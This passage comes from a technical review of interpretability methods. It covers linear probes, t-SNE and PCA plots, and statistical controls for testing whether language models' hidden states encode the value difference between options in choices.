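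On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes did better than probes trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives a correlation of 0.35 for a smaller encoder on topics left out of training, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's hidden states. Gemma's probe also predicted with 77% accuracy which of two tasks the model would choose.

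Changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same is a stronger test. In the earlier report, instructions such as "You hate cheese" produced new utilities that correlated only 0.11 with the old ones. The original probe, applied to hidden states recorded under these instructions, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63. Task content alone can't explain this, because the tasks had not changed.

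Gilg and colleagues got a more mixed result when they instructed Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally scored responses to harmful requests 4.52 points below responses to benign ones, but under this instruction it scored them 1.15 points above. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. Across many tasks, however, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, explaining about 6% of the variance.

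The probe may also measure something broader than preference. It gave true statements higher scores than false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. In Gemma, the averages differed by about 1.9 standard deviations. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar overlap between kinds of value. The researchers compared virtuous with harmful actions, grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and expensive with cheap objects, and found a direction in the hidden states for each contrast. When they tested sentences in which these properties varied independently, the signals for moral, grammatical and economic value were still correlated in many models. A direction that separates good options from bad ones may therefore respond partly to how well their descriptions are written.

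### Several option values in one hidden state

The probes that Luo and colleagues trained on grid navigation come closer to a comparison, because they estimate the values of all four possible moves from one hidden state. Subtracting one estimate from another gives the difference in value between those two moves. Moving straight towards the goal is usually a good strategy, but it can be wrong when an obstacle requires a detour. The probes still ranked the moves correctly in these cases.

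The same researchers studied value differences in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, they let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards. They averaged the hidden states over each product's mention in the prompt, subtracted one product's average from the other's, and trained a linear classifier on the difference to predict which product was better. The classifier was right in about 80–84% of cases, depending on the model. Even in those cases, the model often chose the worse product.

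In this test, the researchers performed the subtraction themselves, and the first product's hidden states couldn't have contained a comparison with a product mentioned later. Matching words in the product description to the shopping request was also a strong baseline, so part of the signal may be textual similarity. In both environments, the researchers tested whether the probes ranked the options correctly. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contain information about which option is better, but weaker evidence that they contain information about how much better it is.

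### Plots that show the upcoming choice

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. In these choices, an option's value is its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. A linear probe at layer 26 identified whether the model favoured the short-term or the long-term option with 99.2% accuracy.

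The researchers also made PCA plots at layer 31 for four tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. They coloured the points once by time horizon, the future moment at which the outcome counts, and once by the model's preference. Horizons formed ordered groups from seconds to centuries. The points for short-term and long-term preferences overlapped heavily at the first token and formed two clean clusters by the last. The researchers conclude that the model turns a continuous representation of time into a binary preference just before it answers.

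Clean clusters of this kind show which option the model will choose, but not how much better that option is. In another test, the researchers offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with deadlines of one to five years. Only the six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option in 47–53% of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later reward from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. A plot coloured by choice could also have two clear clusters for these prompts, even though the choices had little to do with value.

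A signal that predicts choices may also reflect a general attitude. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen trained a linear probe on prompts that produced risk-averse or risk-seeking answers and found a "risk axis" that reliably ordered the models' lottery choices. Shifting hidden states towards risk seeking also made the models more patient about delayed rewards. A hidden state's position on this axis reflects willingness to take risks, which can change while both lotteries stay the same.

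*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) examined choices that depend on accumulating evidence. In its game, one of four buttons produces red 90% of the time, and the other three produce red 50% of the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A produces red on the first try, its probability rises to 37.5%, and if it produces green, it falls to 6.25%. Since the aim is to name the right button, these probabilities can serve as option values.

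The researchers recorded hidden states from gpt-oss-20b in 50 games at high reasoning effort and 50 at low. Linear probes predicted which button the model chose in each round, with an R² above 0.8 at both settings. Probes trained at one setting failed at the other, so the two settings did not share a linear code for the choice.

A PCA plot shows layer 1 hidden states during one game in which the evidence first favoured button C and then, from about round 11, button A. The researchers calculated an average hidden state for each choice and measured which average was closest in each round. With high reasoning effort, the hidden states moved away from C in round 12, were then closest to B, and stayed closest to A from round 14. With low effort, they remained closest to C. This matches the researchers' behavioural model, which predicted that the low-effort version would keep relying on early evidence.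 The researchers describe the result as correlational.

The probes and the plot both use the model's choice as the label, so they do not directly measure how strongly the evidence favoured one button over another. The hidden states came from the last five tokens of the model's written reasoning in each round. If that text already named the chosen button, a probe could predict the choice from the name alone, without detecting any valuation. The strong result as early as layer 1 makes this more plausible. Researchers could test for the value difference by taking only rounds in which the model chose the same button, recording hidden states before the reasoning names it, and trying to predict the gap between the two highest probabilities.

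## Why can a value difference be readable yet invisible in a plot?

Linear probes have recovered option values from several models' hidden states, but a t-SNE plot of the same states may not show them. t-SNE places prompts according to the distances between them, and every dimension of the hidden state contributes to those distances, whereas a linear probe can use one direction and ignore the rest. If value difference has a modest effect along one direction among thousands, a probe may recover it easily even though it barely affects which prompts are neighbours.

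### A constructed example

The following example uses made-up numbers, not measurements from a model. Each hidden state has 1,000 dimensions, and the prompts set two tasks. Let v be a prompt's value difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with all values in that range equally likely in both tasks. The hidden state is

x = t·a + 6v·b + noise

Here a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. t is 0 for the first task and 30 for the second, so the tasks lie 30 units apart, while value difference moves the state by at most 6 units. The noise represents everything else that varies between prompts, such as names and wording, and is independent in each dimension and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

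For two prompts with the same task and the same v, the difference between their noise in any one dimension has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The square of that difference therefore averages 2, and its variance is 2 × 2² = 8. Over 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between the prompts averages 2,000, with a variance of 8,000 and so a standard deviation of about 89.

Changing the task adds 30² = 900 to the average squared distance. Moving v from one end of its range to the other adds 6² = 36. For two randomly chosen prompts, the squared difference in v averages 1/6, so v adds an average of 36/6 = 6.

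| How two prompts differ | Added to squared distance | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 900 | 10 |
| v at opposite ends of its range | 36 | 0.4 |
| v of two random prompts (average) | 6 | 0.07 |

Prompts for the same task are almost always closer together than prompts for different tasks, so the tasks form clusters. Within a task, differences in v account for only about 0.6% of the variation in squared distances. With 200 prompts per task, the 30 nearest neighbours of a prompt with v = 0 would have an average v of about 0.44 by a normal approximation, compared with 0.5 for random neighbours. Bergam and colleagues showed that a constant in the squared distances, such as this 2,000, doesn't affect t-SNE. The random variation around it does, and is much larger than the effect of v. We would expect the plot to show two clusters with the colours for v mixed inside each,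 or at most a faint trend.

A linear readout avoids most of the noise. Projecting a hidden state onto direction b gives

s = 6v + noise in one dimension

Because v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the variance of 6v is 36/12 = 3. The score s is 6v plus noise with a variance of 1. The best linear estimate of v from s is 0.5 + 0.125 × (s − 3), which explains 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the variance in v and has a typical error of about 0.14. The other 999 dimensions don't affect s, but their noise makes up nearly all of the distance between two prompts.

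The t-SNE plot would look almost the same if the 6 in the formula were 0, meaning the hidden states contained no trace of value difference. So a plot that shows tasks but no value gradient is weak evidence that value is absent, though it is better evidence against a large effect. If v moved the state by up to 30 units, as far as the task does, a gradient should be easy to see, and the readout would explain 75/76, or about 99%, of the variance. Going from 75% to 99% takes a 25-fold increase in what v adds to squared distances.

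In *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum*, Ding and Wu (2020) proved a related result for Gaussian affinities like those t-SNE computes from hidden states. They let the number of points and the number of dimensions grow together. If the signal's variance grows more slowly than the number of points, affinities computed from the noisy data provide "limited useful information" about those of the clean data. If it grows at least as fast and the bandwidth is suitable, the noisy affinities come to resemble the clean ones, apart from rescaling and a shift. In the constructed example, the variances are 3 for value and 225 for task, against a total noise variance of 1,000. The theorem describes a limit and uses one bandwidth for all points, so it doesn't give an exact cut-off for a t-SNE plot.

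### Large variance and readability

PCA would do better than t-SNE in this example. The value direction has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4, and each noise-only direction has a variance of 1. With enough prompts, PCA would put task on the first axis and value on the second, although the value direction holds only 0.3% of the total variance. A t-SNE run that starts from a PCA layout might keep some of the value gradient.

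PCA shows the value difference here because the noise is equally strong in every direction. If ten other directions had a noise variance of 9, the value direction would rank twelfth by variance and would not appear in a two-dimensional PCA plot. The ideal readout would still explain 75% of the variance in v, because readability depends on the noise along the direction being read, not on that direction's rank.

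Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component held 93% of the variance in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, across 65,705 hidden states from 88 articles. The figure was about 4% in untrained copies of the model. Variance may be less uneven in hidden states taken only from the last token of each prompt. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the eight highest-variance directions in the middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but ruined the model's text predictions. The directions that dominate a PCA plot therefore needn't contain most of the information the model uses.

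Two properties can also differ greatly in variance when a network has learned both equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and little sign of the complex one. Training the network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning was part of the cause. The paper reports similar biases in transformers.

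In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correct and incorrect equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, their probe found a direction that separated the correct equations from the incorrect ones but accounted for only 1.01% of the variance. The highest-variance direction at right angles to it accounted for 32.56%.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied the names of places and events. For Llama-2-70b, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world with an R² of 0.91 on names left out of training. Yet the first several principal components grouped the names by type of entity. They concluded that location and time were strong enough to appear within the top dozen components. A plot can show only two or three components, so a plot of the first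 two might separate the types of entity without showing where the places are.

### When a quantity does form a line

A quantity can also be obvious in a t-SNE plot. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to control simulated robots and adapt to new tasks from recent experience. In one set of tasks, a cheetah-like robot must run at a target velocity between 0.1 and 3.0. In another, a four-legged robot must move in a target direction. A separate network, the encoder, condenses the last few states, actions and rewards into 16 numbers that represent the task.

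The researchers sampled 200 steps of experience from each task, plotted them with t-SNE, and coloured them by target. In the raw data, the tasks were mixed together. After encoding, each task had its own cluster, and the clusters for the cheetah lay along a line from low to high velocity. The target directions formed a ring, which makes sense because directions repeat after a full turn.

The encoder's training helps explain why the line is so clear. The encoder had to support predictions of the next reward, and the cheetah's reward falls as its velocity departs from the target, so the target had to strongly influence the 16 numbers. Noise also accumulates over fewer dimensions. If the constructed example had 16 dimensions, the standard deviation of squared distances within a task would be √(16 × 8), or about 11. The full range of v would still add 36, more than three standard deviations.

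This plot shows that t-SNE can display a continuous quantity when that quantity has a large enough effect on the vectors. However, the vectors here are learned task representations rather than a language model's hidden states, and the quantity is target velocity rather than the difference between two options' values. The plot therefore gives little evidence of whether value difference has a large enough effect in a language model.

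The size of a written number seems to have a large effect. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variance in distances between language models' representations of numbers. The corresponding figure for v in the constructed example was 0.6%. If the larger value differences in a set of gambles come with larger payoffs, a visible gradient that appears to show the value difference may instead show the size of the payoffs.

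### Partial remedies and their costs

Raising the perplexity is the easiest thing to try. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) added noise to simulated data and measured how well t-SNE preserved neighbours. The best perplexity was consistently larger when it compared the projection with the clean data rather than the noisy data, perhaps because a small perplexity makes t-SNE fit the noise. But raising the perplexity too far extends the affinities to points from other tasks, and no perplexity changes the ratio of 36 to 89 in the constructed example.

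Plotting each task alone removes the gap of 900 but leaves the distances within a task unchanged, so it barely helps t-SNE show v. It helps PCA more because task no longer occupies the first axis. But each plot has fewer points, and separate plots can't show whether the tasks encode value along the same direction.

Subtracting each task's average hidden state keeps all the prompts in one plot. In the constructed example, the two tasks would then overlap completely. But the subtraction can also remove differences in value if value and task are related. Suppose v ran from 0 to 0.5 in one task and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. Three quarters of the variance in v would come from the difference between the tasks, and subtracting their averages would erase that part.

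*Conditional t-SNE* (2019) instead builds the correction into the algorithm, which takes known labels and is meant to show the structure they don't explain. Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Revised Conditional t-SNE*, found that this method fails when the labelled groups are well separated, as the two tasks are here. If all the neighbours that attract a point share its label, the algorithm has no information about which points in the other group resemble it.

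The revised method takes half of the neighbours from other groups and gives them more weight. In synthetic data, it recovered three hidden clusters that the original had wrongly merged. But on real data from pancreas cells, removing differences between measurement technologies lowered the neighbour-preservation score from 0.44 to 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Both versions remove the influence of known labels, but neither strengthens a weak value signal.

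Matched prompts can reduce the noise. A researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in one payoff, subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, and plots the differences. Suppose wording shared within each pair causes 90% of the noise variance in the constructed example. After subtraction, the noise in the squared distance between two plotted points has a standard deviation of about 18. Since v can rise or fall by up to 1 within a pair, it can add up to 12² = 144 to the squared distance, or eight standard deviations. If the prompts in a pair shared none of their noise, the standard deviation would be about 179 and subtraction would help little.

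*EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for changing a model's behaviour through its hidden states, includes two PCA methods for matched pairs. One uses the difference between the two hidden states, and the other measures each hidden state from the pair's midpoint. The midpoint method turns each pair into two mirror-image points, so a plot of 200 pairs has 400 points but only 200 independent ones. With either method, the plot shows how hidden states change within pairs but no longer shows where the original prompts lie. Changing a payoff also changes a number in the text, so the points may reflect the new number rather than the new value difference.

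The most direct remedy is to project hidden states onto a probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues put this direction on the horizontal axis and the direction of greatest remaining variance on the vertical axis. This plot can reveal a signal that PCA misses, but the researcher has chosen the horizontal axis because it shows the property. Using the same prompts to choose the axis and judge the pattern is circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also calls "double dipping".

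In the constructed example, a simple way to find a value direction is to subtract the task averages, multiply each hidden state by its v minus the average v, and add up the results. With 400 prompts, the projection onto this direction would explain about 85% of the variance in v for those prompts and 62% for new ones. If the hidden states contained no information about v, the projection would still explain about 71% for the original prompts, but nothing for new ones. A plot of the original prompts would show a convincing gradient in both cases, so the plot should contain only prompts that were not used to find the direction. Gurnee and Tegmark followed this rule for their maps of places and events.

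Even on held-out data, an evenly spaced gradient along a probe's axis may come partly from fitting the probe. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared PCA with a projection fitted to the numbers' actual values. The fitted projection matched those values more closely but showed less of the compression of large numbers that was visible with PCA. Held-out prompts can also share a confound with the training prompts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes identified three kinds of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy, but differences in prompt format explained the whole result.

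## Which checks show that a separation is real?

A clear plot or an accurate probe can have causes other than the one the researcher has in mind. The projection may have exaggerated the clusters, the probe may be flexible enough to fit any labels, or the labels may simply follow the wording of the prompts. Different checks catch different errors, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

| Step | Error it can catch |
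|---|---|
| 1. Fix the hypothesis, layer and token in advance | Picking the best of many results |
| 2. Measure separation in the original hidden states | Clusters that the projection exaggerated |
| 3. Redraw the plot with other seeds and perplexities | Patterns that depend on the settings |
| 4. Score the plot's neighbourhoods | False neighbours, and true neighbours that the plot pulled apart |
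| 5. Shuffle the labels | Scores that meaningless labels would also reach |
| 6. Compare an untrained model | Structure that the model didn't learn |
| 7. Compare a classifier that has only the prompt text | Labels that are easy to read from the wording |
| 8. Test on new templates and tasks | Results that hold only for the original prompts |

### Checking the plot

The hypothesis should name the property and the kind of separation, because a test for clusters can fail where a test for a linear boundary succeeds. It should also name the layer, because testing many layers makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tests 32 independent layers at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but the bias doesn't disappear. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in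 Small Language Models*, measured this bias by shuffling the labels and keeping the best layer each time. The best layer showed an apparent gain of 0.6 percentage points on average, and more than 1.3 points in 5% of shuffles. A researcher who doesn't know which layer to expect can use one set of prompts to choose it and another to run the test.

For tasks, the measurement in the original space can be a silhouette score or the share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that have the same label. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the score shows what scores chance would produce. If the real score is higher than the scores from all 20 shuffles, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 200 shuffles, it can fall to about 0.005. When several prompts are rewordings of one question, the researcher should move their labels as a block, because shuffling them separately underestimates the scores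 that chance can produce.

van der Hoorn and colleagues show how much the perplexity can matter even when the data are easy. They used three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments, while at 5 and at 68 the clusters came out whole. At 149, 63% of the affinity linked points from different clusters, and the plot mixed them. They also ran UMAP twice with the same settings on data about brain fibres. One group of fibres appeared in two pieces in the first plot and in one piece in the second. The neighbour links that UMAP computes before the layout step connected the whole group, so the split was an artefact.

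Two scores measure how well a finished plot preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness falls when the plot introduces false neighbours, and continuity falls when it separates true ones, a distinction that *Efficient visualization of chemical space* uses to compare maps of molecules. *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formulas:

trustworthiness = 1 − A × Σᵢ Σⱼ∈U(i) (rᵢⱼ − k)

continuity = 1 − A × Σᵢ Σⱼ∈V(i) (r̂ᵢⱼ − k)

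where A = 2 / [nk(2n − 3k − 1)]

Here n is the number of points and k is the size of the neighbourhood. U(i) contains the points among the k nearest to i on the plot but not in the original space, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of j by original distance from i. V(i) contains the points among the k nearest to i in the original space but not on the plot, and r̂ᵢⱼ is the rank of j by distance from i on the plot. A false neighbour therefore lowers the score more if it was originally far away than if it narrowly missed the neighbourhood. Both scores are 1 when the plot preserves every neighbourhood.

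The earlier example had translation prompts at 0, 1 and 3 and gambles at 7 and 9. Suppose a one-dimensional plot moves the prompt at 3 to 12, beyond the gambles, and leaves the other four points in place. With k = 1, A is 2/30, or 1/15. The misplaced prompt's nearest neighbour on the plot is the gamble at 9, which was originally its fourth nearest, so trustworthiness is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. Its original nearest neighbour, the prompt at 1, is third nearest on the plot, so continuity is 1 − 2/15 ≈ 0.87. The other four points keep their nearest neighbours and add no penalty.

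Trustworthiness and continuity don't use the task labels. Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the neighbourhood size k should match the perplexity, so reporting the scores for several values of k is safer. A high score also doesn't rule out exaggerated clusters. Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets keep every point's neighbours in the same order as in the original datasets, so they get the same scores. The measurement in the original space is therefore necessary even when the plot scores well.

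### Why probes need controls too

A linear probe avoids the distortions of a plot, but on long vectors it can fit labels that mean nothing. The hidden states of gemma-7b have 3,072 entries. Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 prompts by coin flips and looks for a probe that gives +1 for every head and −1 for every tail:

w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂xᵢ,₃₀₇₂ + c = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 2,000

These are 2,000 equations with 3,073 unknowns, the weights and the constant c. If the points are in general position (roughly, no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution whatever the coin flips were, and the probe splits the prompts perfectly. A perfect split is possible for any number of points up to 3,073, and with 6,146 points a linear boundary still exists for half of all possible labellings. The equations can also be solved for targets other than +1 and −1, so the probe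 can reproduce 2,000 made-up value differences exactly.

On new prompts, the coin-flip probe would be right about half the time. Its accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence of a real separation, and the researcher has to test it on prompts it hasn't seen. A random split may not be enough, because near-copies of the same prompt can end up in both the training and test sets. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, probed small game-playing agents and kept all the steps of an episode in the same set. The equivalent for prompts is to keep all versions of a gamble in the same set.

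Regularisation makes memorising harder, usually by penalising large weights or using vectors with fewer entries. Kazei reduced hidden states with 2,048 entries to 16 principal components before fitting each probe, using only the training questions to find the components. If value difference has little variance, the discarded components may contain it. Kazei repeated the analysis with 4 to 64 components, and the best accuracy for each property stayed within about 5 points.

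### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They define

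selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it was much better at memorising. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity, but only at some settings. Dropout, the most popular form of regularisation at the time, didn't reliably help. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making words easier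 to identify.

A control task assigns random labels to something that recurs across prompts. In the crossed design of lists, tasks and templates, a researcher could give each of the 25 lists one of four random labels. High accuracy on new combinations would then show that the probe can recognise the lists. If every prompt gets its own random label instead, nothing carries over to new prompts, so a properly tested probe falls to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports control probes of this kind for networks trained to track whether a count is odd or even, among other tasks. On the odd-or-even task, they scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

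The best control depends on the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another prompt will recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success and failure labels only among states at the same position. The probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

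Low selectivity doesn't necessarily show that a probe learned the task itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe was a language model prompted to give the labels. It scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't contain random labels. Hidden states identify words, and each word determines its random label, so a high control score may reflect information already in the hidden states.

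High selectivity also has a limit, because the hidden states may encode a confound rather than the property itself. The probes for three kinds of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* would have a selectivity of about 67 points (100% accuracy against about 33% for shuffled labels), even though they may have detected only the prompt format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states do encode the property.

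### Comparing an untrained model and the prompt text

An untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights, provides a baseline. Its attention layers still mix earlier tokens into the last hidden state, so prompts with similar wording may cluster before the model has learned anything. In the Arithmetic-GPT study, the untrained model's hidden states explained more than half as much of the variance in human choices on left-out problems as the trained model's did. The baseline can also be low. Allchin's weakly trained agents had to track whether a count was odd or even, and a probe for this did only 1 or 2 points better than always guessing the more common answer. The same kind of network reached 100% when Allchin trained it directly on the count. An untrained baseline is therefore likely to be high for properties that depend on which words appear and low for properties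 that require a running calculation.

A classifier trained only on the prompt text tests how easily the label can be predicted from the wording. Researchers keep this classifier simple because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. If word counts predict the label as well as the hidden states do, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model has inferred anything from the prompt.

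Kazei used this comparison to ask whether hidden states show that a small model is about to answer correctly. The main dataset has 784 factual questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones, and some about events after the model's training data ends. The study recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model generated any text, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Four competing classifiers had no access to the hidden states. One used word counts, another used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, and the other two added the subject area and then the difficulty category. Results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

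| What the classifiers predict | Most common label | Best without hidden states | Best probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, facts before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

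On all questions, the probe for correct answers beat always guessing the most common label by 12.4 points, but it beat the best competing classifier by only 2.4. That classifier was a demanding comparison because it used difficulty categories that don't appear in the text. Without them, the gain would be 4.5 points. On samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the gain averaged 4.3 points across all questions, but the gains within the two narrower groups were consistent with zero.

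How much hidden states add to what the question reveals about correctness varies between models, so a study of Qwen3-1.7B alone could understate it. On balanced samples from two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei also fitted probes on one question set and applied them unchanged to the others. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the most common label. Gemma 2 2B's probes had a larger advantage than Qwen's within a single set, but on new sets both models' probes did worse on average than that guess.

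The signal for refusals was clearer. In the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, refusals formed a distinct cluster on a PCA plot, although PCA had no access to the labels. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", which may explain the cluster. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The cluster therefore seems to reflect the opening word the model is about to produce, not a general signal that the model lacks the answer.

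The exact gains also depend on the grading. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers itself, and a stricter AI grader with web search agreed with 87% of its grades. With the stricter grades, the probe's lead over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correct answers. Many questions came from shared templates, and the splits didn't keep similar questions on the same side, which may have helped the text classifiers as much as the probe.

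### A regression for value differences

For a value difference, the counterpart of a cluster score is a regression that includes the likely confounds. Let s be a probe's estimate for a prompt it hasn't seen, or the activity of one unit. The researcher fits

s = b₀ + b₁ΔV + b₂O + b₃M + b₄(ΔV × O) + task terms + error

ΔV is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure payment. O is +1 if the prompt lists the gamble first and −1 if it lists the sure payment first. M is a measure of the size of the numbers, such as the logarithm of the largest payoff. The task terms give each task its own constant. The coefficient b₁ estimates how s changes with ΔV when the other properties stay the same.

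Suppose s has a correlation of 0.54 with value difference and 0.9 with number size, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With only these two predictors, and every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1,

b₁ = (0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

A plot of these prompts could show a gradient in value difference that comes entirely from number size. If the correlation with value difference were 0.70 instead, b₁ would be 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25.

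The b₄ term is needed because a model might compare the first option with the second, whichever is the gamble. Its signal would then rise with ΔV when the gamble comes first and fall when it comes second. In a balanced set of prompts, the two slopes cancel, so b₁ is zero while b₄ is not. A researcher can also multiply ΔV by the task terms to test whether the slope is the same in every task, and add the upcoming choice as another predictor.

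The equivalent of selectivity for a regression compares errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, shuffles the targets ten times, trains a control probe each time, and calculates

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / average control error)

If a probe's predictions of value differences are off by 2 on average and its controls' predictions are off by 8, the error reduction is 0.75. To test whether the hidden states add anything to the numbers in the prompt, the researcher can also fit a linear regression with the payoffs and probabilities as separate inputs. This regression can't multiply them, so a probe that predicts more accurately than it does over a wide range of gambles is better evidence that the network has combined them.

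Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of two properties that always change together in the prompts. The study of three kinds of reasoning took each kind from a different benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the effects of the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. Because removing the effect of the benchmark also removes any effect of the kind of reasoning, this result can't show whether the model distinguished the three kinds. But it does mean that the original accuracy was not evidence that the model distinguished them.

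Testing on new prompt templates shows whether a result depends on wording, both for tasks and for value differences. Testing on new tasks is useful mainly for value differences, because a classifier trained to identify four tasks has no label for a fifth, while a probe trained on gambles can estimate value differences in choices between earlier and later payments.

### Testing a direction on a game left out

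*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a signal found in some gambling games would carry over to another. Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B played a slot machine, an investment game and a wheel of fortune. Every bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so stopping immediately maximised expected value. The labels recorded whether a game ended in bankruptcy or the model chose to stop, so they describe behaviour, not the value difference between betting and stopping, which was always −10% of the stake.

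For each game, the researchers calculated the average hidden state in rounds from bankrupt games and subtracted the average from games where the model stopped. They then used PCA to extract one or two shared directions from two of the games, and measured by AUC how well these separated the endings in the third. As controls, they used random directions and directions calculated from shuffled labels. The main results for Gemma, at layer 22, were:

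| Game left out | One shared direction | Two shared directions | Shared direction, balance removed | Random direction, balance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Investment game | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Wheel | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Random directions in Gemma's original hidden states reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69, above the nominal chance level of 0.5. Bankrupt and stopped games probably differ in so many ways that almost any direction picks up some of the difference. Without this control, the 0.60 for the investment game would have looked like weak transfer. Four of the six results in the first two columns exceeded both controls.

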